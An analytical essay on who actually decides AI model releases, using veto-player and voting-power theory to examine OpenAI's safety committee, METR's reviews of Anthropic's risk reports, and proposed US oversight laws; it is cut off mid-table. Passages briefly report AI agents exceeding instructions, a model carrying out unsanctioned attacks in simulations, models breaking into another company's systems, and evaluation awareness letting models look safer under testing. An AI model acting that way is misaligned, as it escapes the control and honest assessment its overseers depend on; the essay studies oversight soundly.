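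Perhaps no single person or body was decisive. If a release needed approval from both leadership and the committee, and both were against it, neither had a swing, because the release would still have lacked the other's approval if one had changed its mind. Both had reasons to be cautious. Beaumont reports that Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions. Christiano, the committee's new member, had written less than three weeks earlier of "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). None of this shows that the committee voted, or that anyone asked it to.

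Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" while arguing that private companies should not make such decisions. The phrase means that OpenAI acted without outsiders, not that one person inside it acted alone.

Under the ordered-tolerance model, comparing this decision with the previous one can help locate the deciding reviewer's limit. OpenAI released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, with a *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, 25 days before the refusal. If the same people judged both models on the same scale of risk, the limit lay between the two. But it may have moved in those 25 days, given the incidents and the pause in training. The predecessor was not clearly safe, either. Jackson cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, published on the day of the refusal, which found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI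 models.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at the University of Oxford, welcomed the decision but asked for "a way to determine how these decisions were made". The most useful record for working out who was decisive would show what each approver thought before hearing from the others, and whether anybody wanted to release the model. Even with that record, a refusal can show only that somebody has a veto. Identifying a dictator would require a release that went ahead on one person's approval while the others objected.

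## Why might a reviewer with a vote never change the outcome?

A safety officer can hold a veto for years without affecting a single release. If every decision would have been the same without the officer's seat, the officer is a *de facto dummy*, even though the written rule allowed the officer to block any of those releases. A reviewer can end up in this position by deferring to a colleague, but also because of what the other approvers want, which decisions reach the reviewer, and how early they do.

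### A veto that other vetoes make redundant

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) compares political systems' capacity to change policy by looking at their veto players. Under Tsebelis's *absorption rule*, a new veto player doesn't make change any harder if the outcome that player prefers lies within the range that the existing veto players already protect.

Suppose a company tests every new model for 10 weeks, and can change that period only if everyone with a veto agrees. The chief executive would prefer 2 weeks and the head of security 8. Each accepts any proposal that is closer to their preferred number than the present 10 weeks is. The chief executive would therefore accept any cut, and the head of security any period between 6 and 10 weeks, so they could agree on anything in that range.

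Now the company gives a veto to the head of legal, who prefers 6 weeks. By the same test, legal accepts anything between 2 and 10 weeks, which includes every period the other two could agree on, so legal's veto blocks nothing. This holds whatever the present testing period is, as long as legal prefers a period between 2 and 8 weeks. A head of legal who preferred 9 weeks would make a difference by rejecting a cut to 7 weeks that the other two would accept.

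When a board decides two questions at once, fewer vetoes are redundant. Suppose the company also sets a period of limited access before general release. The chief executive wants no testing and no limited access, and the head of security wants 10 weeks of each. Legal wants 2 weeks of testing and 8 of limited access, so its preference is between the others' on each question. The present policy is 3 weeks of testing and 7 of limited access, and somebody proposes 5 weeks of each. If all three care equally about both periods, the proposal is closer than the present policy to what the chief executive and the head of security each want, but further from what legal wants, so legal blocks it.

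On a graph of the two periods, the outcomes that the chief executive and security protect form the straight line between their preferred points. A head of legal who wanted 4 weeks of each would be on that line and could never block anything they both accepted. This is because everyone closer to a proposal than to the status quo is on the same side of a straight line halfway between the two, so if the chief executive and security are both on that side, anyone directly between them is too.

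If all reviewers judge releases by the same risk estimate, the other veto players will accept any release that the strictest one accepts, so their vetoes never change the outcome. When such a board requires unanimity, every reviewer has a veto, and the strictest one alone decides.

The absorption rule requires knowing what each veto player wants. In a review of research on veto players, Ganghof (2003) separates quantitative studies that assume the players' preferences from those that try to measure them. Guessing a reviewer's limit from their job title would be assuming it, and a wrong guess could make a useful veto look redundant.

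### Decisions that never reach the reviewer

A reviewer with a veto can block only the decisions that come to it. Microsoft and OpenAI used to review new models through a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures dated from 2021 (Microsoft, 2023). The two companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Their staff then documented for the board how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. Several frontier models, including GPT-4, went through this process, and Microsoft separately reviewed the safety of its own products afterwards. Microsoft's description omits the number of members from each company and the voting rule, so it is unclear whether either company could block the other.

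In May 2026, a jury heard evidence about this board in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", as *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports.

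Microsoft had earlier told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". That does not contradict Campbell, because the test could have switched to a newer model later.

If Campbell's account is right, the board had no chance to refuse the Indian test in advance. Once the model was in use, anyone who objected would have had to win a vote to withdraw it.

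Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the company's legal team had decided a later model did not need to go through the board. According to AI Directory, she testified that this was false.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. This may be the episode that Murati described. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, to assume the allegation was true. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion about governance, so his answer is not evidence that the events took place.

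The jury sided with Altman, and Musk planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the lawsuit concerned whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't establish what the legal team had decided about one model.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises another account, from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey based on interviews with insiders. According to the book, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The joint board had apparently done its work, but the directors above it had been told the wrong result.

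Murati's testimony shows why it matters who can exempt a model from review. Suppose a release needs approval from both the chief executive and a safety board. The safety board then has a veto and a Banzhaf measure of 1/2. If the legal team can exempt a model, the chief executive needs the support of either the legal team or the safety board. The rule becomes [3; 2, 1, 1], under which the safety board has no veto and its measure falls to 1/4. If the chief executive can also grant the exemption, or can claim without challenge that the legal team has granted it, the chief executive is a dictator and the safety board is a dummy.

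A written rule can also keep a reviewer from changing the outcome by letting others override the reviewer's veto. *Veto Games*, a study of legislatures, notes that a veto which a simple majority can override is "identical to no veto" in its simplified model, where members simply vote for whichever outcome they prefer. The majority that passed the proposal can pass it again. Even a veto that only a unanimous legislature can override is weaker than an absolute one. If a company's directors approve releases by majority and can overrule the safety officer by the same majority, the officer can only force a second vote. That might still change some minds, since the directors would have to vote against a specific objection.

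### Too little time and too few people

Fortune (2024), citing people familiar with the situation, reported that OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in 2024. According to three anonymous sources in the Sun Journal, some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush through a new testing protocol to meet the May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. Before the testing began, the company had invited employees to a party celebrating the model.

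Neither report shows that the testers had a vote on the release, but anyone who did have one depended on what the testers could find in the time available. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each day of testing has a 5 per cent chance of revealing it. With the same veto, a reviewer who approves unless the tests reveal a flaw would stop this model 37 per cent of the time after nine days of testing and 79 per cent after thirty.

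If a release needs a reviewer's explicit yes, the reviewer can withhold it until the tests are finished. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases, seems to have done something like this. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, asked its chair, Zico Kolter, whether the committee had ever had to halt or mitigate a release. Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential.

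Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions, a figure Lopatto and Field (2026) also reported from the courtroom. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes, the committee had delayed a model "many other times" by asking for information or more data before its final review. Kolter added that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

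This is good evidence that the committee can affect when a model comes out, but weaker evidence that it has changed what OpenAI releases, because the published testimony leaves out which models were delayed, for how long, and what OpenAI changed in the meantime. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's leadership would have preferred to release the models sooner and gave way, or that it already wanted more time, in which case the models would have come out late even without the committee.

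In September 2026, Not For Private Gain called the delays encouraging but doubted that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, had the resources for its job. The group found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit employed anyone to support its oversight of the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants and run general operations. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. The company is supposed to provide the nonprofit with staff and resources for free, but the agreement covering this is not public, so the committee may have help that outsiders don't know about.

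The criticism came after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. Not For Private Gain asked whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to keep OpenAI's models contained. If nobody had, the committee's authority over safety could not have helped, because its members would not have known there was anything to stop.

Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. The committee's handful of part-time directors oversee the company, but they probably depend on these employees for most of what they know about a model. Christiano, the committee's newest member, hoped to contribute "expertise and assistance", but a specialist who can ask better questions still needs somebody to run the tests.

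OpenAI's directors had faced a similar difficulty before. Natasha McCauley, who resigned from the board in November 2023, testified that the directors had come to doubt whether they could trust what Altman was telling them. That month they used their strongest formal power and dismissed him. But they failed to persuade executives and employees that the company needed a new chief executive, and the vote changed the outcome for only a few days before Altman returned.

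### When the threat of a veto is enough

A veto that nobody has used may still affect every release, because the people who propose releases can adjust to it in advance. Suppose everyone at a company knows that the safety reviewer accepts a risk of at most 1 per cent. A new model poses a risk of 3 per cent, so the product team spends two months adding safeguards to bring the risk down to 1 per cent, and the reviewer approves the model. If the reviewer had been a dummy, the team would have submitted the model at 3 per cent, and the company would have released it. In both cases the records show an approval and no veto.

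Refusals occur when the team misjudges the reviewer's limit or takes a chance on it. Suppose the team's model has a risk of 2 per cent, and the team thinks the reviewer's limit is equally likely to be 1 or 2 per cent. Reducing the risk to 1 per cent would take four weeks. A refusal would delay the model by ten weeks in total, including that work. Submitting the model now would therefore delay it by five weeks on average, so the team does the four weeks of work first and the reviewer has no reason to refuse. If a refusal caused a delay of only six weeks, the average delay from submitting now would be three weeks. The team would then take the chance, and the reviewer would refuse the model half the time. A veto that causes a longer delay can therefore lead to fewer refusals.

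In August 2026, OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model after internal tests failed to rule out critical cyber capabilities. It planned more testing and stronger security before any release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's leaders may have expected the Safety and Security Committee to refuse if they went ahead. They may also have been following the company's Preparedness Framework, which Axios gives as the reason for the slowdown, or acting on their own concerns. If no reviewer refused anything, a count of vetoes would miss the delay.

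### What approval records can establish

Suppose a company looks back over 20 decisions and finds no *reversals*, meaning decisions that turned out differently because of a particular reviewer. It would be natural to conclude that the reviewer has no influence. But if each decision has the same probability p of a reversal, independently of the others, the probability of seeing none in 20 is

(1 − p)²⁰

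If a reviewer reverses each decision independently with probability p, the chance of no reversals in 20 decisions is (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.139. At 95 per cent confidence, a record of 20 decisions with no reversals therefore rules out only reversal rates above about 14 per cent. A reviewer who reverses one decision in ten would have a 12 per cent chance of producing the same record.

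| Decisions without a reversal | Highest reversal rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45 per cent |
| 10 | 26 per cent |
| 20 | 14 per cent |
| 59 | 5 per cent |
| 299 | 1 per cent |

A company that makes ten major release decisions a year would need almost six years to lower the limit to 5 per cent, and thirty to lower it to 1 per cent. The reviewers, the models and probably the rule would change in that time, so the assumption of a constant probability would not hold.

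A reviewer with a very low reversal rate may still be useful. Suppose one model in 50 is too dangerous to release, and the safety reviewer stops all of those models and approves the rest. Over 20 decisions, this perfect reviewer has a 67 per cent chance of never refusing a release.

A single clear reversal is enough to show that a reviewer is not a dummy. Kolter's two formal requests might be examples, if OpenAI would otherwise have released the models on schedule. The rate of such requests is unknown because the number of models the committee reviewed is not public. If the committee reviewed 20, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 28 per cent.

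Records of individual votes contain more information than records of outcomes, but they can still mislead. Counting swings would make even a veto player who never refuses look decisive in every release that passed. To tell whether a reviewer changed an outcome, the company needs to know what would have happened without that reviewer. The clearest case is a release that the reviewer stopped after all the other approvers had agreed to it. Earlier versions of a proposal can also help, if they show that the product team added a safeguard because it expected the reviewer to object.

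### Advisers without a vote

Some formal dummies appear to have a lot of influence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on certain drugs and medical devices. The experts vote in public, but the agency makes the decision and does not have to follow their vote. In the theory of weighted voting, such a committee is a dummy, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

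Suppose a committee of this kind votes for 100 drugs and against another 100. The agency approves 90 of the first group and 30 of the second, turning down the other 70. Its decisions match the committee's advice in 160 of the 200 cases (90 + 70), or 80 per cent.

In this example, a drug's chance of approval is three times as high after a positive vote as after a negative one. If the committee and the agency look at much the same evidence, this difference could come from the drugs themselves rather than from the committee's influence. Suppose two bodies never communicate, and each independently reaches the right answer 90 per cent of the time. Both are right in 81 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 1 per cent, so they agree in 82 per cent. They agree slightly more often than the imagined committee and its agency, although neither influences the other.

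Even when the agency follows a unanimous vote on a drug, it might have made the same decision without the committee. To measure the committees' influence, researchers would need to know which way the agency was leaning before each meeting and how often it then changed its position.

An adviser with no vote may also have no right to be consulted. Even if an agency follows its advisers' advice closely, they have less influence if it consults them less often.

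## Do more vetoes make releases safer?

A board that decides on releases can mistakenly release an unsafe model or block a safe one. If everyone else votes as before, giving another reviewer a veto makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common, because a veto can only block releases.

Suppose five reviewers each have one vote, approve an unsafe model 20 per cent of the time and refuse a safe one 10 per cent of the time. They judge independently, so one reviewer's mistake about a model doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that all five approve an unsafe model is 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent, and the chance that all five approve a safe one is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent.

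| Approvals needed | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 41% |

A company that switches from a majority to unanimity therefore releases far fewer unsafe models, but it also blocks two safe models in five.

### What each mistake costs

The best rule depends on how common unsafe models are and how much harm they do. Both enter through one number:

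β = (odds that a model is unsafe) × (cost of releasing an unsafe model / cost of blocking a safe one)

Raising the quota from 3 to 4 affects only the models that get exactly three approvals, which are 7.3 per cent of safe models and 5.1 per cent of unsafe ones. The change is worth making if β exceeds 7.3/5.1, or about 1.4. The same calculation for the other quotas gives the best rule for every value of β.

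| β | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | Two approvals or fewer |
| 0.04 to 1.4 | Three approvals |
| 1.4 to 51 | Four approvals |
| 51 to 1,845 | Unanimity |
| Above 1,845 | Release nothing |

Suppose one model in 20 is unsafe, so the odds are 1 to 19, and releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Then β is about 5, and requiring four approvals is the best rule. If blocking a safe model counts as a loss of 1, the average loss per model is 0.30 with three approvals (a simple majority), 0.11 with four and 0.39 with five (unanimity). Unanimity is worse than a simple majority here, even though unsafe releases are weighted so heavily.

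Unanimity becomes the best rule when the cost ratio reaches about 1,000, which may be reasonable for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. Above a ratio of about 35,000, even five approvals do not justify a release, because one in 35,000 unanimously approved models would still be unsafe.

This way of choosing a quota comes from economics. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) studied organisations whose members share a goal but make mistakes when they judge projects. They proved that the best quota rises as the projects get worse, and that a simple majority is best when β is 1 and members make both kinds of error equally often. They left out the case in which an organisation should reject every project.

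They also found that when the two error rates are equal, the best quota moves closer to a majority as the members get better at judging. So when β is high, requiring more approvals partly makes up for less accurate reviewers.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

In a committee, every member evaluates every project. Sah and Stiglitz compared this with a *hierarchy*, in which a project moves up to the next level only if the level below approves it, and a *polyarchy*, in which a project goes ahead as soon as any one unit approves it. A hierarchy accepts the same projects as a committee that requires unanimity, and a polyarchy accepts the same projects as a committee that requires only one approval.

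A company that sends each model to the security team, then the safety team and then the chief executive is a hierarchy. This takes less work than a committee because the first refusal ends the process. With the five reviewers above, an unsafe model would go through 1.25 reviews on average and a safe one 4.1, whereas a committee always carries out five. But a safe model has to wait for each review in turn. The company would be a polyarchy if a product team could take a model to another office after one had refused it. With five such offices, two thirds of unsafe models would be released.

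In their 1984 working paper *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz judged the conditions under which polyarchies do better to be "more plausible" than those that favour hierarchies. That may be true of ordinary business projects, but it is a poor guide to releasing frontier models. Their 1988 model measures success by the organisation's own profit, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on people outside the company. A company that counted only its own losses would underestimate β and set its quota too low.

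Requiring unanimity or only a single approval is usually not the best choice, according to a later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*. On the five-member board, unanimity is best only when β is between 51 and 1,845, and a single approval is best only when β is close to zero.

A company can reduce both errors by adding reviewers without giving each of them a veto. If nine reviewers with the same error rates decide by majority, they release 2.0 per cent of unsafe models and block 0.09 per cent of safe ones, compared with 5.8 and 0.9 per cent for five reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz found that as a committee grows, the best quota rises by less than the number of members added. If the two error rates are equal, it rises by about one for every two new members.

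In principle, enough reviewers could make mistakes as rare as anyone likes. Sah (1991) compares this to the Moore–Shannon theorem in engineering, which shows how to build a completely reliable system from unreliable parts. The theorem requires an infinite number of parts, which implies an infinite cost. A more immediate problem for a release board is that its members' mistakes are probably not independent.

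### When everyone relies on the same evidence

Suppose that one unsafe model in ten produces reassuring test results that lead all the reviewers to approve it. They judge the other nine independently, as before. If all five have a veto, the board releases an unsafe model with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵, or 10.03 per cent, which is more than 300 times the rate for independent reviewers.

| Reviewers, each with a veto | Unsafe released, independent errors | Unsafe released, some shared evidence | Safe blocked |
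|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.03% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.00% | 65% |

The first two or three vetoes still help. Increasing the number of vetoes from five to ten lowers the rate of unsafe releases by 0.03 percentage points, and the board then blocks almost two thirds of safe models. Giving one of the five reviewers a separate source of evidence would be far more useful. If that reviewer approved only 20 per cent of the models that misled the other four, the rate of unsafe releases would fall from 10 to 2 per cent, and the board would not block any more safe models than before.

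Anthropic's Risk Reports give an idea of how much evidence reviewers share. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. The reviewers work for METR, which evaluates AI systems. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore find mistakes in Anthropic's reasoning but had no separate way to find mistakes in the test results.

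Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

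Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations: "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe." Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. If this ability leads a model to behave better in tests, everyone who relies on those tests will overestimate its safety. Another review of the same results, such as Claude's review in the report, would not remove this shared error.

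Reviewers with the same evidence can still disagree about what follows from it. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim about the risks of AI systems automating research. An extra reviewer can therefore catch a weak argument. The assumption that shared evidence makes everybody approve is too strong for errors in reasoning, and fits best when the evidence itself is wrong.

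Anthropic later gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of this evidence had several plausible readings. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check which reading fits best.

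People can share assumptions as well as data. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges treats this as a conflict of interest. These connections might also make METR more likely to make the same errors as the companies, even if everyone is honest, although the disclosure doesn't show how much more likely.

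### Should the best reviewer decide alone?

So far all the reviewers have been equally accurate, a case the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet studied in 1785. By *Condorcet's jury theorem*, if the members of an odd-sized group of three or more judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than any one member, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time in a group of 5 and about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 101.

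Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked what a group should do when its members share a goal but differ in ability. The best rule is a weighted majority in which a member who is right with probability p has the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

A member's weight should be the logarithm of their odds of being right. Suppose a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time approves it. The odds that it is safe are now 9 to 1. If a second, independent reviewer who is right 60 per cent of the time also approves it, those odds are multiplied by 1.5. A refusal would divide them by 1.5. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the board can add up the weights for and against release and choose the side with the larger total. A reviewer who is right half the time has a weight of zero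 and should be a dummy.

A reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.20. Four colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time have weights of 0.41 each, or 1.62 together, so the best rule makes the best reviewer a dictator, whom the four cannot overrule even if they all agree. If the four are each right 70 per cent of the time, their combined weight is 3.39 and the best reviewer should not decide alone. The best rule is then [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], under which a release needs either the best reviewer and one colleague, or all four colleagues.

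| Colleagues' accuracy | Best reviewer alone | One vote each | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90.0% right | 78.6% right | 90.0% right |
| 70% | 90.0% right | 89.0% right | 91.7% right |

Compared with letting the best reviewer decide, equal votes lower the board's accuracy by more than 11 percentage points when the other four reviewers are weak. When those four are better, the ideal weights raise accuracy by less than 2 points. Counting their votes starts to help when they are right about 63 per cent of the time, and a company would struggle to measure its reviewers that precisely.

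In *The essential ranking of decision rules in small panels of experts*, Karotkin, Nitzan and Paroush count only seven rules that can be the best one for some panel of up to five members. These include letting one expert decide and taking a simple majority. A simple majority of five can be best only if the three least accurate members have at least as much combined weight as the two most accurate.

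These results assume that errors are independent, that each reviewer is equally accurate on safe and unsafe models, that both kinds of model are equally common and that both mistakes are equally bad. If either of the last two assumptions fails, the weights stay the same but the quota changes, and the total weight in favour must exceed the total weight against by more than ln β. For example, if approving an unsafe model is the worse mistake and β is 5, a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time, beside four at 60 per cent, is no longer a dictator, because a release also needs the approval of at least two colleagues. The four colleagues still cannot approve a model without the best reviewer, who therefore has a veto.

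### Measuring a reviewer's accuracy

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer when unsafe models are rare. If one model in 50 is unsafe, somebody who approves everything is right 98 per cent of the time. The formula would give this person a weight of 3.89, compared with 2.20 for the reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time, even though automatic approval provides no information about whether a model is safe. A company therefore needs to know how often each reviewer approves safe models and how often they approve unsafe ones. A reviewer who approves both equally often should have no weight.

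The share of unsafe models that a reviewer misses is very hard to estimate. A reviewer who has caught ten out of ten could still be missing up to 26 per cent of unsafe models, at 95 per cent confidence. If a company makes ten release decisions a year and one model in 50 is unsafe, it would take about 50 years to review ten unsafe models. Blocked models provide little evidence, because nobody finds out what they would have done after release.

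A released model that has caused no disaster may also have been more dangerous than it looked. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has only taught them to score well on the tests. If a company can't reliably tell which models were unsafe, it can't tell which reviewers were right about them. Testing reviewers with planted flaws would give the company a larger sample, though of less serious dangers.

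### When reviewers vote strategically

A reviewer who can block a release single-handedly might still approve a model after seeing a worrying result. In 1998, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed why jurors who must agree unanimously could vote against their own evidence, even if they all want the right verdict.

Suppose the five reviewers again approve 20 per cent of unsafe models and 90 per cent of safe ones when they follow their own evidence, and β is 1. Under unanimity, one reviewer's vote matters only if the other four approve. Each approval multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 4.5, so four multiply them by about 410. If the remaining reviewer's own result is worrying, it divides the odds by 8. That leaves them at 51 to 1 in favour of safety, so this reviewer should still approve.

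But if everyone ignores worrying results, the approvals contain no information. In equilibrium, where no reviewer could do better by voting differently, a reviewer with a worrying result approves 45 per cent of the time. The board then releases 5.6 per cent of unsafe models and blocks 25 per cent of safe ones. A board that needs only a majority of three approvals releases almost as few unsafe models, 5.8 per cent, and blocks only 0.9 per cent of safe ones.

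More vetoes can make unsafe releases more common. With the same error rates and strategic voting, a unanimous board of three members releases 3.4 per cent of unsafe models, a board of five releases 5.6 per cent, and the rate approaches 9.3 per cent as the board grows. The rate rises because each added veto gives the other members more reason to discount their own worrying results.

Sah and Stiglitz had considered strategic members ten years earlier and concluded that each member should follow their own evidence, whatever the others do, if that member approves at least half of good projects and at most half of bad ones. The five reviewers meet this condition. But the proof compares following the evidence only with voting against it, not with approving everything, which is what a member of a unanimous board is tempted to do.

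Strategic voting is a problem here because unanimity is the wrong rule when β is 1. Unanimity is best when β is between 51 and 1,845, and in that range a reviewer with a worrying result should refuse even if the other four approve. Strategic voting becomes a problem again if reviewers disagree about β. A safety reviewer who puts it at 100 would vote honestly, while a head of product who puts it at 1 might approve everything.

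Peter Coughlan replied to Feddersen and Pesendorfer in 2000 that real juries talk before they vote. If members want similar things, they can report their evidence honestly in a straw poll and then all vote for whatever the combined evidence supports. With β at 1, the five reviewers would approve whenever at least three had seen reassuring results. They would make the same decisions as under majority rule, so their vetoes would neither do harm nor make releases safer. Coughlan also noted that a jury that fails to agree usually leads to a new trial, so holding out has less serious consequences. A refusal on a release board may similarly lead to more testing rather than to the developer abandoning the model.

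Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in a laboratory in the same year. Under a unanimity rule, many participants voted strategically, but juries of six convicted the innocent less often than juries of three, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The participants knew exactly how reliable their evidence was, which release reviewers do not, so the experiment is better evidence of how people reason than of how often a real board would make mistakes.

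Discussion also works less well when members are unsure what their colleagues want. David Austen-Smith and Feddersen found in 2006 that honest reports are then harder to get under unanimity than under other rules. On a release board, discussion can also spread one reviewer's mistake to the rest, especially if the others tend to defer. The reviewers would therefore do better to write down their judgements before they meet.

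## Do governments and outside auditors hold a veto?

Most of the reviewers so far work for the company whose model they judge. A government or an outside auditor could also hold a seat, and its power would depend on what the rule lets it do. It has a veto if a release needs its consent. It also has one if it can order a halt, but it must act to use it. If it can only report, it is a dummy in the formal sense, however good its reports are. In early December 2026, most outside bodies could only report.

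### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that each company should set up. The company runs controls that monitor its models, and an internal team checks the controls. An outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports.

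The auditor has no vote on releases, so it is an advisory reviewer, like the external reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The board committee must make sure the company fixes any problems the others find. The committee might treat this duty as a right to hold back a model, but none of the four layers explicitly gives it that right.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), they have until 31 December to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum standards for those controls, and they "aim" to hold a first committee meeting on compliance. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline and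 still release several models before its auditor reports anything. The pledges are also voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

State laws go further because they are binding, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes those in California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They mostly require companies to disclose information to the public or the state rather than ask permission.

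### What the US government can already do

An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give federal agencies early access to their most capable models. The scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026), so on paper the government is a dummy.

In practice it may have a veto. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's review framework a "de facto" licensing system. If companies wait for the government's approval before every major release, its refusal can stop one, whatever the order says about voluntary participation. But the administration has not published the framework, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers or what happens to a company that goes ahead anyway. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH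 AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release, partly so that Congress could see the rules it might be about to write into law. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.)

Companies may cooperate because the government has other powers it could use. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safety guardrails. If that is right, the licence requirement gave Commerce a veto over foreign access to those models, but not over a release inside the United States.

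### Approval or a power to block?

Several bills in Congress would write the government's powers into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones as of 4 December, when none was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has also circulated its own bill, which Hashim (2026) describes and criticises in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

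| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who can stop a release | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | A model that meets the standards can probably go out |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Secretary | The release goes ahead |
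| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to | The release goes ahead |

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, makes the regulator a veto player by default, whereas the FRONTIER Act treats the Commerce Secretary's silence as approval. The two rules would give the same results if officials had unlimited time and staff, because a regulator that wanted to stop a model could do so under either.

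Suppose instead that the regulator finishes only 70 per cent of its reviews by the planned release date. When it finishes, it refuses 80 per cent of unsafe models and mistakenly refuses 10 per cent of safe ones.

| | Approval required | Power to block |
|---|---|---|
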